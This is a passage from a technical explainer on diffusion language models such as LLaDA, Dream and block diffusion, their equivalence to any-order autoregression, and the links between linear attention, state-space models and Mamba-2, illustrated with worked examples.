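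| Reuse of activations | Store keys and values from earlier tokens | Recompute keys and values at every step |

The last row follows from the first, because a newly filled word can alter the vectors at every other position. To write a 512-token answer in 256 steps, LLaDA processes all 512 positions 256 times, or about 131,000 position updates, while a GPT-style model with a cache processes each new token once. The difference in time is smaller than the difference in position updates because processors handle many positions in parallel.

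Developers have found partial remedies. According to *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026), Fast-dLLM stores keys and values even though they are slightly out of date and refreshes them at regular points.

The rest of the transformer stays the same: the embeddings, attention heads, feed-forward layers, residual stream and final output matrix. The clearest evidence is that Nie and colleagues trained two models with about 1.5 billion parameters, one autoregressive and one diffusion-based, and both have 22 layers, vectors of 2,048 entries, 32 attention heads and feed-forward layers of the same width.

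LLaDA 8B differs a little more from LLaMA3 8B. Groups of heads in LLaMA3 share keys and values, which makes the cache smaller. LLaDA has no exact cache to shrink, so its developers gave each head its own keys and values, then narrowed the feed-forward layers to compensate for the larger attention layers. The smaller pair shows that diffusion doesn't require these adjustments.

*Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) retrains an existing Qwen-style transformer for denoising. Its code changes a single setting to switch the attention from causal to bidirectional, and leaves the layers, position encoding and output matrix unchanged.

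### Dream starts from an autoregressive model

Dream has the same basic training task as LLaDA, but it starts from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. Its developers trained those weights to restore masked text on another 580 billion tokens. They had to account for the different positions at which autoregressive and mask-filling models make their predictions.

An autoregressive transformer predicts the token at position $i+1$ from the vector at position $i$. LLaDA instead predicts a masked token from the vector at the masked position itself. In "Rain fell ▢ night", LLaDA predicts the missing word from the vector at position 3. Dream predicts it from the vector at position 2, the position of "fell", as Qwen would. Unlike Qwen, Dream can also use "night", because its attention is bidirectional. The first word has no other word to its left, so its prediction can come from a start-of-text marker.

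*Dream 7B* explains that this shifted target preserves what the original weights had learned about positions. The shift also means that a researcher who applies the logit lens to Dream must look for the prediction of a masked word one position to the left of the mask.

The shift is helpful but optional. *TESS 2* (2025) describes shifted and unshifted prediction as theoretically equivalent, but reports that the shifted version learned faster. *BYOD* (2026) converts models from four families without the shift, predicting each masked token at its own position. It freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices called LoRA adapters.

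*UNIFUSION* (2026) gives a rule for gradually opening the causal mask during conversion. Every position can always attend to itself and to earlier positions. At training update $k$, each connection to a later position is open with probability $\min(1,k/K)$, where $K$ is the number of updates in the transition. About half of these connections are open halfway through the transition, and all of them are open by the end.

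Dream's developers also changed the weight in the loss. LLaDA gives every gap in a text the same weight, $1/t$, but a gap surrounded by visible words is easier to fill than one in the middle of a long masked stretch. Dream's weight for a gap at position $n$ is

$$w_n=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\in V}\text{Geo}(p,|n-i|-1),$$

where $V$ is the set of visible positions and Geo is a geometric distribution, which shrinks as the distance $|n-i|$ grows. Each visible word adds to the weight, and nearby words add most. The setting $p$ controls how quickly their influence fades.

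On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Dream's base model scored 69.5, compared with 65.9 for LLaDA and 71.9 for Qwen2.5. On Sudoku puzzles, Dream scored 81.0, LLaDA 46.0 and Qwen2.5 21.0. *Dream 7B* emphasizes that Dream used only a quarter of LLaDA's training data, but that figure excludes the 18 trillion tokens used to train the Qwen weights Dream started from. A diffusion model can also be strong without starting from autoregressive weights. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that iLLaDA, LLaDA's successor trained from scratch, has a higher average score than both LLaDA and Dream.

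### Writing in blocks

Block-wise decoding combines the two generation methods by writing blocks from left to right and denoising within each block. With blocks of three words, the program would finish "Rain fell all" before starting "night in Oslo", but it could choose "all" before "Rain".

LLaDA can generate text in blocks without further training, and its chat model sometimes works poorly otherwise. Padding in the training data made the chat model assign very high confidence to end-of-text tokens, so low-confidence remasking, which keeps the most confident predictions, retained far too many of them. The chat model's accuracy on GSM8K was 72.0 per cent with random remasking but only 12.9 per cent with low-confidence remasking. Using low-confidence remasking within blocks of 32 tokens raised accuracy to 73.8 per cent. The base model was trained without this padding, and blocks made almost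 no difference to its score.

These blocks change only the order in which LLaDA fills in masks. Its attention still covers the full sequence, including the masks in later blocks, so filling a later block can change the vectors in an earlier one. *Encoder-Decoder Diffusion Language Models for Efficient Training and Inference* (2025) points out that such models allow only approximate caching.

A model trained on blocks can use an exact cache. Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Block Diffusion*, apply the chain rule to blocks instead of single tokens:

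$$\log p_\theta(x)=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log p_\theta(x^b\mid x^{<b}).$$

Here $x^b$ is block $b$ out of $B$, and $x^{<b}$ is everything before it. Denoising supplies each factor. Their transformer uses a block-causal mask, which for four tokens in two blocks is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&-\infty&-\infty\\0&0&-\infty&-\infty\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first two tokens can attend to each other but not to the second block, so their keys and values stay valid once their block is complete. The answer can also be any length, because the program can keep adding blocks.

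Training is more complicated than for either parent method, because the network must learn to denoise the first block but also needs a clean copy of it to denoise the second. Arriola and colleagues therefore feed in a noisy copy and a clean copy of the text together. Each noisy token can attend to the noisy tokens in its own block and to the clean tokens in earlier blocks.

With one token per block, this diffusion model should match an autoregressive one, but at first it did worse. On a standard collection of news text, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was at most 25.56, compared with 22.88 for the autoregressive model. The two losses were equal on average, but random masking hid only about half the tokens at a time, so the diffusion model had fewer predictions to learn from at each update. When the researchers trained it with every token masked, its perplexity fell to 22.88,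 the same as the autoregressive model's.

Larger blocks let a model write more tokens in parallel. *SDAR* (2025) covers models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters and blocks of 4 to 64 tokens. In its experiments, autoregressive models made better starting points for block diffusion than masked diffusion models did. However, *Set Diffusion* (2026) notes that the fixed order of the blocks makes it harder to fill a gap at an arbitrary place in the text.

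### Other kinds of noise

Uniform-noise diffusion replaces words with random ones from the vocabulary, so "Rain fell all night" might become "Rain copper all seven". The input doesn't mark "copper" and "seven" as noise, so the network has to predict the correct word at every position. The sampler can therefore replace a word it chose earlier, as DiffusionGemma's does. Bertolani and colleagues report that masking became more common because studies generally found that it trained more stably and performed better.

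In continuous diffusion, the program turns each word into an embedding and then adds random numbers to that vector, whereas masked and uniform diffusion alter the words before embedding them. The network removes the noise over several steps, and the program converts the final vectors back into words. Dieleman attributes the revival of this approach mainly to its promise for generating text in very few steps. Continuous methods don't have to choose each word separately at every step, so in theory they can avoid combinations such as "all heavily" even with a single step.

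## Masked diffusion as autoregression in any order

LLaDA's training loss, with its random masking rates and factor of $1/t$, equals the chain-rule loss of an any-order autoregressive model, averaged over every order in which the tokens could be generated. A network trained this way has therefore learned to generate text one token at a time in any order. Whether its output counts as non-autoregressive depends on how the program samples tokens from the network.

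Uria, Murray and Larochelle trained networks with the any-order loss in 2014, before there were diffusion models for text. *Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (Hoogeboom, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2021) showed that this loss matches diffusion with mask tokens when the steps become infinitely small. *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (Ou, Nie and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to the losses then in use for language models, including the one with the factor $1/t$.

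### The two-token case

Suppose the training data is a list of two-word names. One name in eight begins with "Marie", and half of those are "Marie Curie", so "Marie Curie" makes up 1/16 of the list. Nobody else on the list is called Curie.

The loss on a prediction, in bits, is $-\log_2$ of the probability the model gives to the correct word. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and 1/8 gives 3 bits. Let $a_1$ be the loss on "Marie" when both words are hidden, and $b_1$ the loss on "Marie" when "Curie" is visible. Similarly, let $a_2$ be the loss on "Curie" when both words are hidden, and $b_2$ the loss on "Curie" when "Marie" is visible.

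Diffusion training hides each word with probability $t$, which gives four cases:

| Hidden words | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $t^2$ | $a_1+a_2$ |
| Only "Marie" | $t(1-t)$ | $b_1$ |
| Only "Curie" | $t(1-t)$ | $b_2$ |
| Neither | $(1-t)^2$ | 0 |

Multiplying each cost by its probability, adding the results and dividing by $t$ gives the expected loss at masking rate $t$. Averaging over all rates from 0 to 1 then gives

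$$\int_0^1\big[t(a_1+a_2)+(1-t)(b_1+b_2)\big]\,dt=\frac{a_1+a_2+b_1+b_2}{2}.$$

An autoregressive model that writes from left to right has a loss of $a_1$ on "Marie" and then $b_2$ on "Curie". From right to left, it has a loss of $a_2$ on "Curie" and then $b_1$ on "Marie". The mean of the two totals is also $(a_1+a_2+b_1+b_2)/2$.

Without the factor $1/t$, the average would be $(a_1+a_2)/3+(b_1+b_2)/6$. No mixture of the two orders could produce these unequal weights, because each order includes one word predicted without context and one predicted with it.

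A model that has learned the list perfectly gives "Marie" a probability of 1/8 and then "Curie" a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 3 + 1 = 4 bits. In the reverse order, it gives "Curie" 1/16 and then "Marie" 1, for a loss of 4 + 0 = 4 bits. Both orders give the name its correct probability of 1/16, and the diffusion loss is also 4 bits.

### Any number of tokens

*DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof for longer texts. In a text of $L$ tokens, each prediction task is to guess one particular token when a particular set of $n$ other tokens is visible and the rest are hidden. Both losses are weighted sums of the loss on each task, so they are equal if each task has the same weight in both sums.

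In diffusion training, the probability that exactly these $n$ tokens are visible is $(1-t)^n t^{L-n}$. Dividing by $t$ and averaging over all masking rates gives the task's weight,

$$\int_0^1(1-t)^n\,t^{L-n-1}\,dt=\frac{n!\,(L-n-1)!}{L!}.$$

An any-order autoregressive model performs the same task whenever the $n$ visible tokens come first in the order and the guessed token comes next. The tokens before it can be arranged in $n!$ ways and those after it in $(L-n-1)!$ ways, so this happens in a fraction $\frac{n!\,(L-n-1)!}{L!}$ of all orders, which equals the task's weight in masked diffusion.

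For example, the model predicts "fell" from "Rain" and "night" in 2 of the 24 orders of "Rain fell all night", so that prediction has a weight of 1/12. The integral for $L=4$ and $n=2$ is also 1/12.

Hoogeboom and colleagues explain the result more intuitively. As the masking rate rises from 0 to 1, each token is masked at a random moment. These moments are independent and follow the same distribution, so every masking order is equally likely. Generation reverses the process and restores the tokens one by one in a uniformly random order.

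The equality requires the network's predictions to depend only on the visible tokens, not on the masking rate. Ou and colleagues proved that the correct predictions have this property. They then removed the masking rate from the inputs of SEDD, an earlier diffusion model, and the smaller network predicted text better. Its perplexity on WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, was 38.83, compared with 41.84 for SEDD. When they trained the new network with each of four equivalent losses, including the any-order one, its perplexity on WikiText2 ranged from 38.26 to 39.98. They attribute the differences to random variation in the training updates.

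Treating diffusion as writing in a random order also shows that many denoising steps are unnecessary. Hoogeboom and colleagues point out that a model that writes 256 tokens in 1,000 steps must leave the text unchanged in at least 744 of them. If the network's predictions don't depend on the masking rate, they stay the same until the text changes, so the program can reuse them. According to Ou and colleagues' formula, writing $l$ tokens in $n$ steps then takes $n(1-(1-1/n)^l)$ passes through the network on average, or about 226 in this example.

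Hoogeboom and colleagues also compared the two kinds of model on text8, a standard test of predicting text character by character, in pieces of about 250 characters. Their any-order model needed 1.43 bits per character, close to the 1.45 of a diffusion model with 1,000 steps. A transformer that learned only one order needed 1.35. Learning every order is harder because it involves many more kinds of prediction. A four-token text has 32 combinations of a token to guess and a set of visible tokens, and a left-to-right model has to learn only four of them.

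The equality does not depend on bidirectional attention. A transformer with a causal mask can learn the same any-order loss if the tokens are shuffled and the network receives each one's original position. AO-GPT, a later decoder-only model, also uses this approach. In the text8 comparison, a causal model trained this way did considerably worse, at 1.64 bits per character.

### When the orders disagree

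Exact probabilities give the same result in every order, but a trained network only approximates them, and its design doesn't guarantee that its approximations will agree across orders.

Suppose the only mistake in the model of the name list is that it gives "Marie" a probability of 1/2 instead of 1 when "Curie" is visible. From left to right, "Marie Curie" still has probability 1/16, so the loss is 4 bits. From right to left, the probability falls to 1/32, so the loss is 5 bits. The diffusion loss is the mean of the two, 4.5 bits.

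This is slightly more than the true negative log-likelihood for a program that picks the order by tossing a coin. Such a program writes "Marie Curie" with probability 3/64, the mean of 1/16 and 1/32, or about 4.42 bits. The diffusion loss is only an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood because the mean of the logarithms differs from the logarithm of the mean. Turok and colleagues show that the bound is exact only if every order gives the text the same probability.

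Ou and colleagues expect the orders to disagree in general, and suggest viewing the model as an ensemble of autoregressive models that share one network. Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026) give an example from images in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*. They used RandAR, an any-order autoregressive model that divides an image into 256 tokens. To classify an image, they compute its probability under each class label and choose the label that makes the image most probable.

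For some images, the chosen label depended on the order of the tokens. With one random order, the classifier was right on 67.0 per cent of the ImageNet validation images. Averaging the log-probabilities over 20 orders raised this to 76.9 per cent, above the 70.1 per cent of a version trained only to read images row by row. But differences between orders can be hard to see in overall scores. On a set of small photographs, Hoogeboom and colleagues found that the scores for a few randomly chosen orders differed by less than 0.02 bits per value, out of about 2.7.

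### The cost of filling several tokens at once

The equality applies to programs that fill in one token at a time. If the program instead draws both words of a name independently in the same step, even the perfect model generates "Marie Curie" with probability 1/8 × 1/16 = 1/128 instead of 1/16, a log loss of 7 bits instead of 4.

The lost probability goes to names that are not on the list. The program writes "Curie" after another first name with probability 7/128, seven times as often as it writes "Marie Curie". The network's predictions are all correct, so better training would not help.

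Hoogeboom and colleagues derived the number of bits needed in the general case. Let $L_t$ be the average number of bits needed to encode a token when $t-1$ others are visible. Filling in $k$ tokens one at a time, starting at step $t$, takes $L_t+L_{t+1}+\dots+L_{t+k-1}$ bits on average. Filling them all in at step $t$ takes $k\,L_t$ bits, because the model predicts each one without seeing the others. For "Marie Curie", $L_1$ is 3.5 bits and $L_2$ is 0.5 bits, which gives 4 bits one at a time and 7 bits together.

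More context generally makes a token easier to predict, so $L_t$ falls during generation. Filling in several tokens at once raises the total loss more where $L_t$ falls faster. Hoogeboom and colleagues therefore gave more of a fixed number of passes to the stretches where $L_t$ changes most. On text8, cutting the number of passes from 250 to 20 raised the loss only from 1.43 to 1.51 bits per character. The increase is probably this small partly because randomly chosen positions are often far apart, so their characters depend only weakly on each other.

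*Self-Speculative Masked Diffusions* (Campbell, De Bortoli and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to recover some of the lost dependence. Most of the transformer uses bidirectional attention and drafts a word for every gap, as in ordinary masked diffusion. The last part uses a causal mask over the tokens in the order chosen for filling them, so it can check each draft given the drafts before it.

Suppose the draft is "Marie Newton", which is not on the list. The program accepts "Marie", which comes first in the order. The causal part then gives "Newton" a probability of 0 after "Marie", so the program rejects it and draws a replacement from the surnames whose probability after "Marie" is higher than it was in the draft, such as "Curie". If the draft had been "Marie Curie", the program would have accepted both words, because "Curie" is more probable after "Marie" than it was in the draft. In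 a longer text, the program keeps the words before the first rejected one, replaces that word and runs the network again for the rest.

Adding a causal, autoregressive check to a diffusion model roughly halved the number of passes needed to reach a given quality, both for text from a model the size of GPT-2 and for protein sequences.

### Training a model to prefer some orders

The diffusion loss weights every order equally, but LLaDA and most of its successors start by filling in the positions they predict with the highest confidence. Much of training therefore goes to orders that the models rarely use during generation.

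Garg, Kohli and Sarawagi (2025), in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models*, use training to learn which orders to favour. They hide each position with probability $t^{w}$, where $w$ is learned separately for each position, rather than using the same probability $t$ for all of them. A high $w$ keeps a token visible for longer as the masking rate rises, so the model tends to restore that token earlier during generation.

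If the first word of a name has $w=2$ and the second has $w=1$, the first word is the last to disappear two thirds of the time. With the corresponding weights, the loss becomes

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(a_1+b_2)+\tfrac{1}{3}(a_2+b_1).$$

This is still an average of autoregressive losses, but left to right now counts twice as much as right to left. For the model whose orders disagree, the average is about 4.33 bits instead of 4.5. Training can reduce the loss further by giving more weight to the order with the lower loss.

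Garg and colleagues tested the method on six datasets of tables, where the columns have no natural order, using very small models of about 86,000 parameters. Learning the order reduced the validation loss on four datasets and increased it slightly on the other two. The tables the models generated were not much more realistic. The researchers suspect that learning the order makes the training signal noisier. They did not test the method on text, where left to right is already a good order.

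The learned preferences also do not depend on the tokens. They can favour the "age" column over the "income" column, for example, but they cannot make the next column depend on the age the model has just filled in. A confidence rule can take that age into account, because the network's confidence changes with every new token.

### Measuring the order a program uses

Turok and colleagues keep the training unchanged but evaluate the model differently. The usual score for a masked diffusion model is the diffusion loss, which assumes that the model fills positions in a random order. Their method, DUEL, computes the exact probability of a text under the rule the program actually uses to choose positions.

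A text's probability can be calculated exactly when a deterministic rule chooses which positions to fill, because the rule always chooses the same positions when the same tokens are visible. Although a text of $L$ tokens has at least $L!$ orders, the rule can produce it in only one, and all the others have probability zero.

DUEL finds this order by replaying the generation. It starts with all positions masked, runs the network and uses the rule to choose a position. It records the probability of the correct token there, reveals that token instead of sampling one, and repeats until no masks are left. The product of the recorded probabilities is the exact probability of the text. If the rule reveals several tokens in one step, their separate probabilities all enter the product, so the result includes any drop in probability from filling them in together.

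The name example shows how much the rule matters. Each row of the table uses the same network in a different way:

| How the program fills in "Marie Curie" | Cost if the orders agree | Cost if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| First name, then surname | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Surname, then first name | 4 bits | 5 bits |
| One at a time, in random order | 4 bits | 4.42 bits |
| Both at once | 7 bits | 7 bits |

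The diffusion loss in the second case is 4.5 bits, whichever rule the program uses. An exact score can be lower or higher, so DUEL does not inherently favour diffusion models.

In Turok and colleagues' experiments, the exact scores were consistently better than those from the usual bound. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, an autoregressive model had a perplexity of 17.54. Sahoo and colleagues' masked diffusion model scored 22.98 under the usual bound and 21.86 under DUEL, which reduced the gap to the autoregressive model by about a fifth. For the block diffusion model with blocks of four tokens, DUEL reduced the gap by 31 per cent. These scores were computed using a confidence rule within blocks and filling in one token per step.

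The change also lowers estimates of how much compute diffusion training needs. Nie, Zhu and others had concluded in *Scaling up masked diffusion models on text* (2025) that a masked diffusion model needs about 16 times as much training compute as an autoregressive model to reach the same loss. When Turok and colleagues rescored the same trained models with DUEL, the factor fell to between 9 and 10. Between a third and a half of the apparent disadvantage therefore came from how it was measured.

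LLaDA 8B also answered multiple-choice questions better when DUEL scored the possible answers. Its average accuracy on six tests was 54.3 per cent with the usual bound, 56.8 with a confidence rule and 58.5 with a left-to-right order. Turok and colleagues included only tests with fairly long answers, because order makes little difference in short answers.

Left to right was thus the best of these methods for LLaDA on average, though its training did not favor that order. The lower estimate of the compute gap also comes from scoring the diffusion models from left to right, one token at a time. Both results come from using diffusion models in the same way as GPT.

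DUEL can compare different rules for the same network, but the usual bound cannot, because it does not depend on the rule. Turok and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 compare texts written with different rules, without telling it which rule produced which text. Claude had a clear preference in 14 pairings of rules, and DUEL ranked the rules the same way in all 14. MAUVE, which compares generated text with human text, matched Claude's preference in 12. Generative perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to another model, matched it in only 8, partly because repetitive text scores well. These results are encouraging, but they rely on one language model's judgement of quality.

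### Samplers that revise their text

DUEL does not work for programs that can change a token after filling it in. Suppose a program writes "Marie", adds "Newton", masks the first name again and replaces it with "Isaac". The finished text is "Isaac Newton", but the program could also have reached it by writing and discarding other words. The probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all these histories, so DUEL cannot compute it by replaying a single one. DUEL also excludes rules that choose positions at random, for a similar reason.

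Masking a token again changes only the sampling. The network may still have learned from the any-order loss, but the output no longer follows the chain rule along one order. The proof also does not cover models such as DiffusionGemma, which learn to correct random words instead of filling in masks, so they are not simply any-order autoregressive models.

### What "non-autoregressive" can mean

A masked diffusion model predicts each hidden token's probabilities given the visible tokens. An any-order autoregressive model also does this, and the same loss can train both. "Non-autoregressive" can therefore describe only how the program uses these probabilities, not the model's weights.

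If the program fills in one token per step and never changes it, the model is autoregressive in the any-order sense, even if a confidence rule picks the positions. This was true of LLaDA's base model in the benchmark runs that used as many steps as tokens. The scores from those runs are evidence that a model can write well without a fixed left-to-right order, but not that it can write well in parallel. An any-order autoregressive model could also fill in the end of the path first in Trainin and colleagues' puzzle.

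Generation becomes non-autoregressive when the program fills in several tokens at once, independently of each other, or when it revises tokens it has already written. Revision can repair the mistakes that come from filling in several tokens at once, but it means a text's probability can no longer be calculated simply. LLaDA can switch from autoregressive to non-autoregressive generation by changing the number of steps, with the same weights and attention layers and no causal mask in either case.

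## Linear attention, state-space models and the boundary of the transformer

LLaDA changes how a transformer generates text but keeps its attention layers. Linear attention and state-space models instead replace softmax attention with a recurrence, and most published models of this kind still generate text from left to right. Researchers disagree about whether these models are transformers, partly because some of the recurrences compute exactly the same function as a simplified form of attention.

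### Removing the softmax

For a single position $t$, and without the scaling factor $\sqrt{d_k}$, the output of causal softmax attention is

$$o_t=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_s)\,v_s}{\sum_{s=1}^{t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_s)}.$$

The program can't evaluate $\exp(q_t\cdot k_s)$ until it has both the query $q_t$ and the key $k_s$, so it has to keep each key for as long as a later query might use it.

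Linear attention, which Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2020, drops the exponential. The simplest version drops the denominator too. The query is then the same in every term of the sum and can move outside it:

$$o_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}v_s\,(k_s^{\top}q_t)=\Big(\sum_{s=1}^{t}v_sk_s^{\top}\Big)q_t=S_tq_t,\qquad S_t=S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top}.$$

The matrix $S_t$ is the state. It has one row for each entry of a value vector and one column for each entry of a key vector, so its size does not depend on the length of the text. Once the program has added a token's contribution to the state, it can discard that token's key and value.

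Suppose keys have two entries and values are single numbers. The first token has key (1, 0) and value 4, and the second has key (0, 1) and value 2, so the state is (4, 2). A query of (1, 0) returns 4, and a query of (0, 1) returns 2. A third token with key (0.6, 0.8) and value 1 changes the state to (4.6, 2.8), so the query (1, 0) now returns 4.6 instead of 4. Only two keys of this size can be perpendicular to each other, so a third has to overlap with at least one of them.

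Practical versions usually pass the queries and keys through a simple function first. Some also restore a denominator. In *Linear Attention for Efficient Bidirectional Sequence Modeling*, Afzal, Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025) keep a second running sum, $z_t=z_{t-1}+k_t$, and divide the output by $q_t\cdot z_t$. But Dao and Gu (2024) found in *Transformers are SSMs* that a denominator made most of the variants they tried unstable.

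Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, worked out what linear attention loses. The exponential is an infinite sum,

$$e^x=1+x+\frac{x^2}{2}+\frac{x^3}{6}+\dots,$$

and the same regrouping turns each term into a recurrence of its own. Linear attention is the one that belongs to $x$. If a query and key have a dot product of 2, this term contributes 2 to a total of about 7.4. The state for $x^2$ has a column for every pair of key entries, and the one for $x^3$ has a column for every triple. With 64-entry keys, these states have 4,096 and 262,144 columns, compared with 64 for linear attention.

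In language models of about 300 million parameters, Mongaras and Larson kept softmax's exponential but replaced its denominator with an ordinary vector norm. The loss closely followed that of softmax attention on all three training datasets. This suggests that the exponential's higher-order terms explain more of softmax attention's advantage than the fact that its weights add up to one.

### The state-space recurrence

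State-space models arrive at a similar recurrence from the mathematics of systems that change continuously over time. Dao and Gu write it as

$$h_t=A_th_{t-1}+B_tx_t,\qquad y_t=C_t^{\top}h_t.$$

These are the equations that Maharaj and colleagues gave in simplified form, except that the indices are shifted and $A$, $B$ and $C$ can now differ from token to token. In early state-space models such as S4 they were constant, so the whole layer could run as a convolution, but it treated every token the same way. Mamba computes them from the input, so a layer can keep some inputs in its state and ignore others, which is what its developers mean by a "selective" model.

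The model learns a rate of decay, $A$, and a step size, $\Delta_t$, and combines them as $A_t=e^{\Delta_tA}$, a formula that comes from its continuous-time origin. With a rate of −0.693, a step of 1 multiplies the old state by 0.5, and a step of 2 multiplies it by 0.25. In a selective model the step size depends on the token, so the model discards more of the old state at some tokens than at others.

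Substituting the recurrence into itself gives each output directly in terms of the inputs:

$$y_j=\sum_{i\le j}M_{ji}x_i,\qquad M_{ji}=C_j^{\top}A_{j:i}B_i,\qquad A_{j:i}=A_jA_{j-1}\cdots A_{i+1}.$$

The product $A_{j:i}$ transforms the contribution of input $i$ as the state is updated from position $i$ to position $j$. When $i=j$, the product is empty and equals the identity matrix.

In the smallest possible example, the state is a single number, $A$ is 0.5, $B$ and $C$ are 1, and the inputs are 4, 2 and 1. Starting from zero, the recurrence gives

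$$h_1=4,\qquad h_2=0.5\times4+2=4,\qquad h_3=0.5\times4+1=3.$$

The matrix form gives the same results in one multiplication:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&1&0\\0.25&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4\\2\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4\\4\\3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The third row, for example, is 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 3.

This matrix replaces the attention matrix. Each row corresponds to a position that receives information, and each column to a position that supplies it. The entries above the diagonal are zero, as they would be with a causal mask. Unlike softmax weights, the entries in a row don't have to add up to one, and those in the third row add up to 1.75.

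In the first two columns of the matrix, the third row (0.25, 0.5) is exactly half of the second (0.5, 1), because position 3 can receive the first two inputs only through the state at position 2, which has already combined them into a single number. A state with $N$ entries loosens this restriction, but any block of the matrix on or below the diagonal still has rank at most $N$, which means that all its rows are combinations of at most $N$ rows. Mathematicians call such a matrix $N$-semiseparable. Dao and Gu showed that multiplying by an $N$-semiseparable matrix and running a state-space model with $N$ state entries are the same operation. Softmax attention doesn't impose this rank limit on its matrices.

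### Where attention and state-space models coincide

Dao and Gu's "state-space duality" identifies a kind of state-space model that is also a kind of attention. On the state-space side, each $A_t$ must be a single number times the identity matrix, $A_t=a_tI$, so that all entries of the state decay at the same rate. The numbers can then move to the front of the product:

$$M_{ji}=(a_ja_{j-1}\cdots a_{i+1})\,(C_j^{\top}B_i)=L_{ji}\,(C_j^{\top}B_i).$$

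On the attention side is masked kernel attention, in which the score is a plain dot product and the mask multiplies it:

$$Y=(L\circ QK^{\top})V,$$

where $\circ$ means multiplication entry by entry. The two formulas agree if $C$ plays the part of the queries, $B$ of the keys and $x$ of the values. The mask $L$ must be 1-semiseparable, which is to say built from products of the numbers $a_t$. The three-by-three matrix in the example is such a mask, since $B$ and $C$ were both 1.

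Several published designs differ only in the values of $a_t$. If every $a_t$ is 1, $L$ has ones on and below the diagonal, and the result is plain linear attention with a causal mask. RetNet uses the same decay at every step. Mamba-2, the model Dao and Gu designed around the duality, computes $a_t$ from the token.

In softmax attention, the causal mask adds minus infinity to the scores for later tokens. When Mamba-2 is written as attention, its mask multiplies the scores by zero above the diagonal, and below it by a factor that usually shrinks with distance. This mask therefore carries information about word order as well as blocking later tokens, and Dao and Gu consider it a more principled alternative to positional embeddings. NVIDIA's hybrid model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), built mostly on Mamba-2 layers, has no positional embeddings.

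Under these conditions, the recurrence and the attention formula compute the same function. For $T$ tokens and a state of size $N$, the attention formula takes on the order of $T^2N$ operations and the recurrence takes $TN^2$. With 16,000 tokens and $N=64$, the recurrence needs 250 times fewer operations, but it makes poor use of processors designed for large matrix multiplications. Mamba-2 therefore splits the text into chunks, using the attention formula within each chunk and passing a state from one chunk to the next. In Dao and Gu's tests, this method ran two to eight times faster than Mamba's original code, and it was faster than an optimized version of softmax attention from about 2,000 tokens onward.

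The original Mamba doesn't quite meet the conditions because each entry of its state decays at its own rate, so its matrix is a sum of $N$ masked matrices instead of one. Dao and Gu write that this form loses its "attention-like interpretation". Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, counts such models as masked linear attention with a separate mask for each entry of the state. How much of the state-space family counts as attention therefore depends partly on how many masks one allows.

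### What the duality does not cover

The title *Transformers are SSMs* is broader than the paper's theorem. In a footnote, Dao and Gu explain that the connections concern only "certain flavors of attention" and that the title pays homage to *Transformers are RNNs*, an earlier paper by Katharopoulos and colleagues. Later in the paper, they state that the duality does not extend to standard softmax attention. Turning attention into a recurrence with a fixed-size state requires writing the score as a dot product of finite-dimensional vectors, and the exponential in softmax would need infinite-dimensional ones.

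A softmax attention layer also has a cache that grows with the text. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a hybrid with 120 billion parameters, gives dimensions for both kinds of memory. For every token, each attention layer stores two keys and two values of 128 entries each, or 512 numbers. Each Mamba-2 layer has 128 heads with a state of 64 × 128, or about a million numbers in total, however long the text is. The Mamba-2 layer therefore stores more than the attention layer until the text reaches 2,048 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the attention layer stores more than 60 times as much as the Mamba-2 layer.

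The extra memory gives a transformer access to individual tokens. The cache keeps a separate key and value for each one, so a query can still single out a telephone number from many pages earlier. The softmax makes the selection sharp, since a key whose score is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. A recurrent state instead merges the tokens, as when the third key in the earlier example changed the answer from 4 to 4.6. *InfoMamba* (2026) makes a similar point about state-space models with diagonal transitions, which can approximate attention well when it falls mainly on nearby tokens but can need a very large state to match sharp peaks on distant ones. Larger states do help, and Mamba-2 became better at recalling paired items in Dao and Gu's tests as they raised $N$ from 16 to 64 and then 256.

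These limits concern exact equivalence, and a trained recurrent model may do well on ordinary text without reproducing softmax attention. Dao and Gu's 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 had nearly the same perplexity as a transformer of the same size on a standard text collection (6.09 versus 6.13).

### Still one token at a time

These architectural changes don't affect how the models generate text. Mamba-2's mixer has no softmax, but the model still ends with an output matrix and a softmax over the vocabulary. The program feeds each sampled token back in to update the state, so Mamba-2 is autoregressive, like the original Mamba.

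These models are called "parallel" because the program can apply the chunked method to the whole text during training. During generation, it switches to the recurrence. Both methods give the same next-token probabilities, apart from rounding.

The left-to-right direction comes from the zeros above the diagonal of $L$, but linear attention also works without them. Afzal and colleagues fill in the upper half of the mask, so that influence fades in both directions, and compute the result with one recurrence running forward and another backward. Simply adding the two outputs would count the current input twice. In the example with inputs 4, 2 and 1, the forward pass gives 4 at the second position and the backward pass gives 2.5, for a total of 6.5, while the two-sided mask gives 0.5 × 4 + 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. With corrections for this double counting, linear attention can be used in a model like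 BERT.

### Correcting the state instead of adding to it

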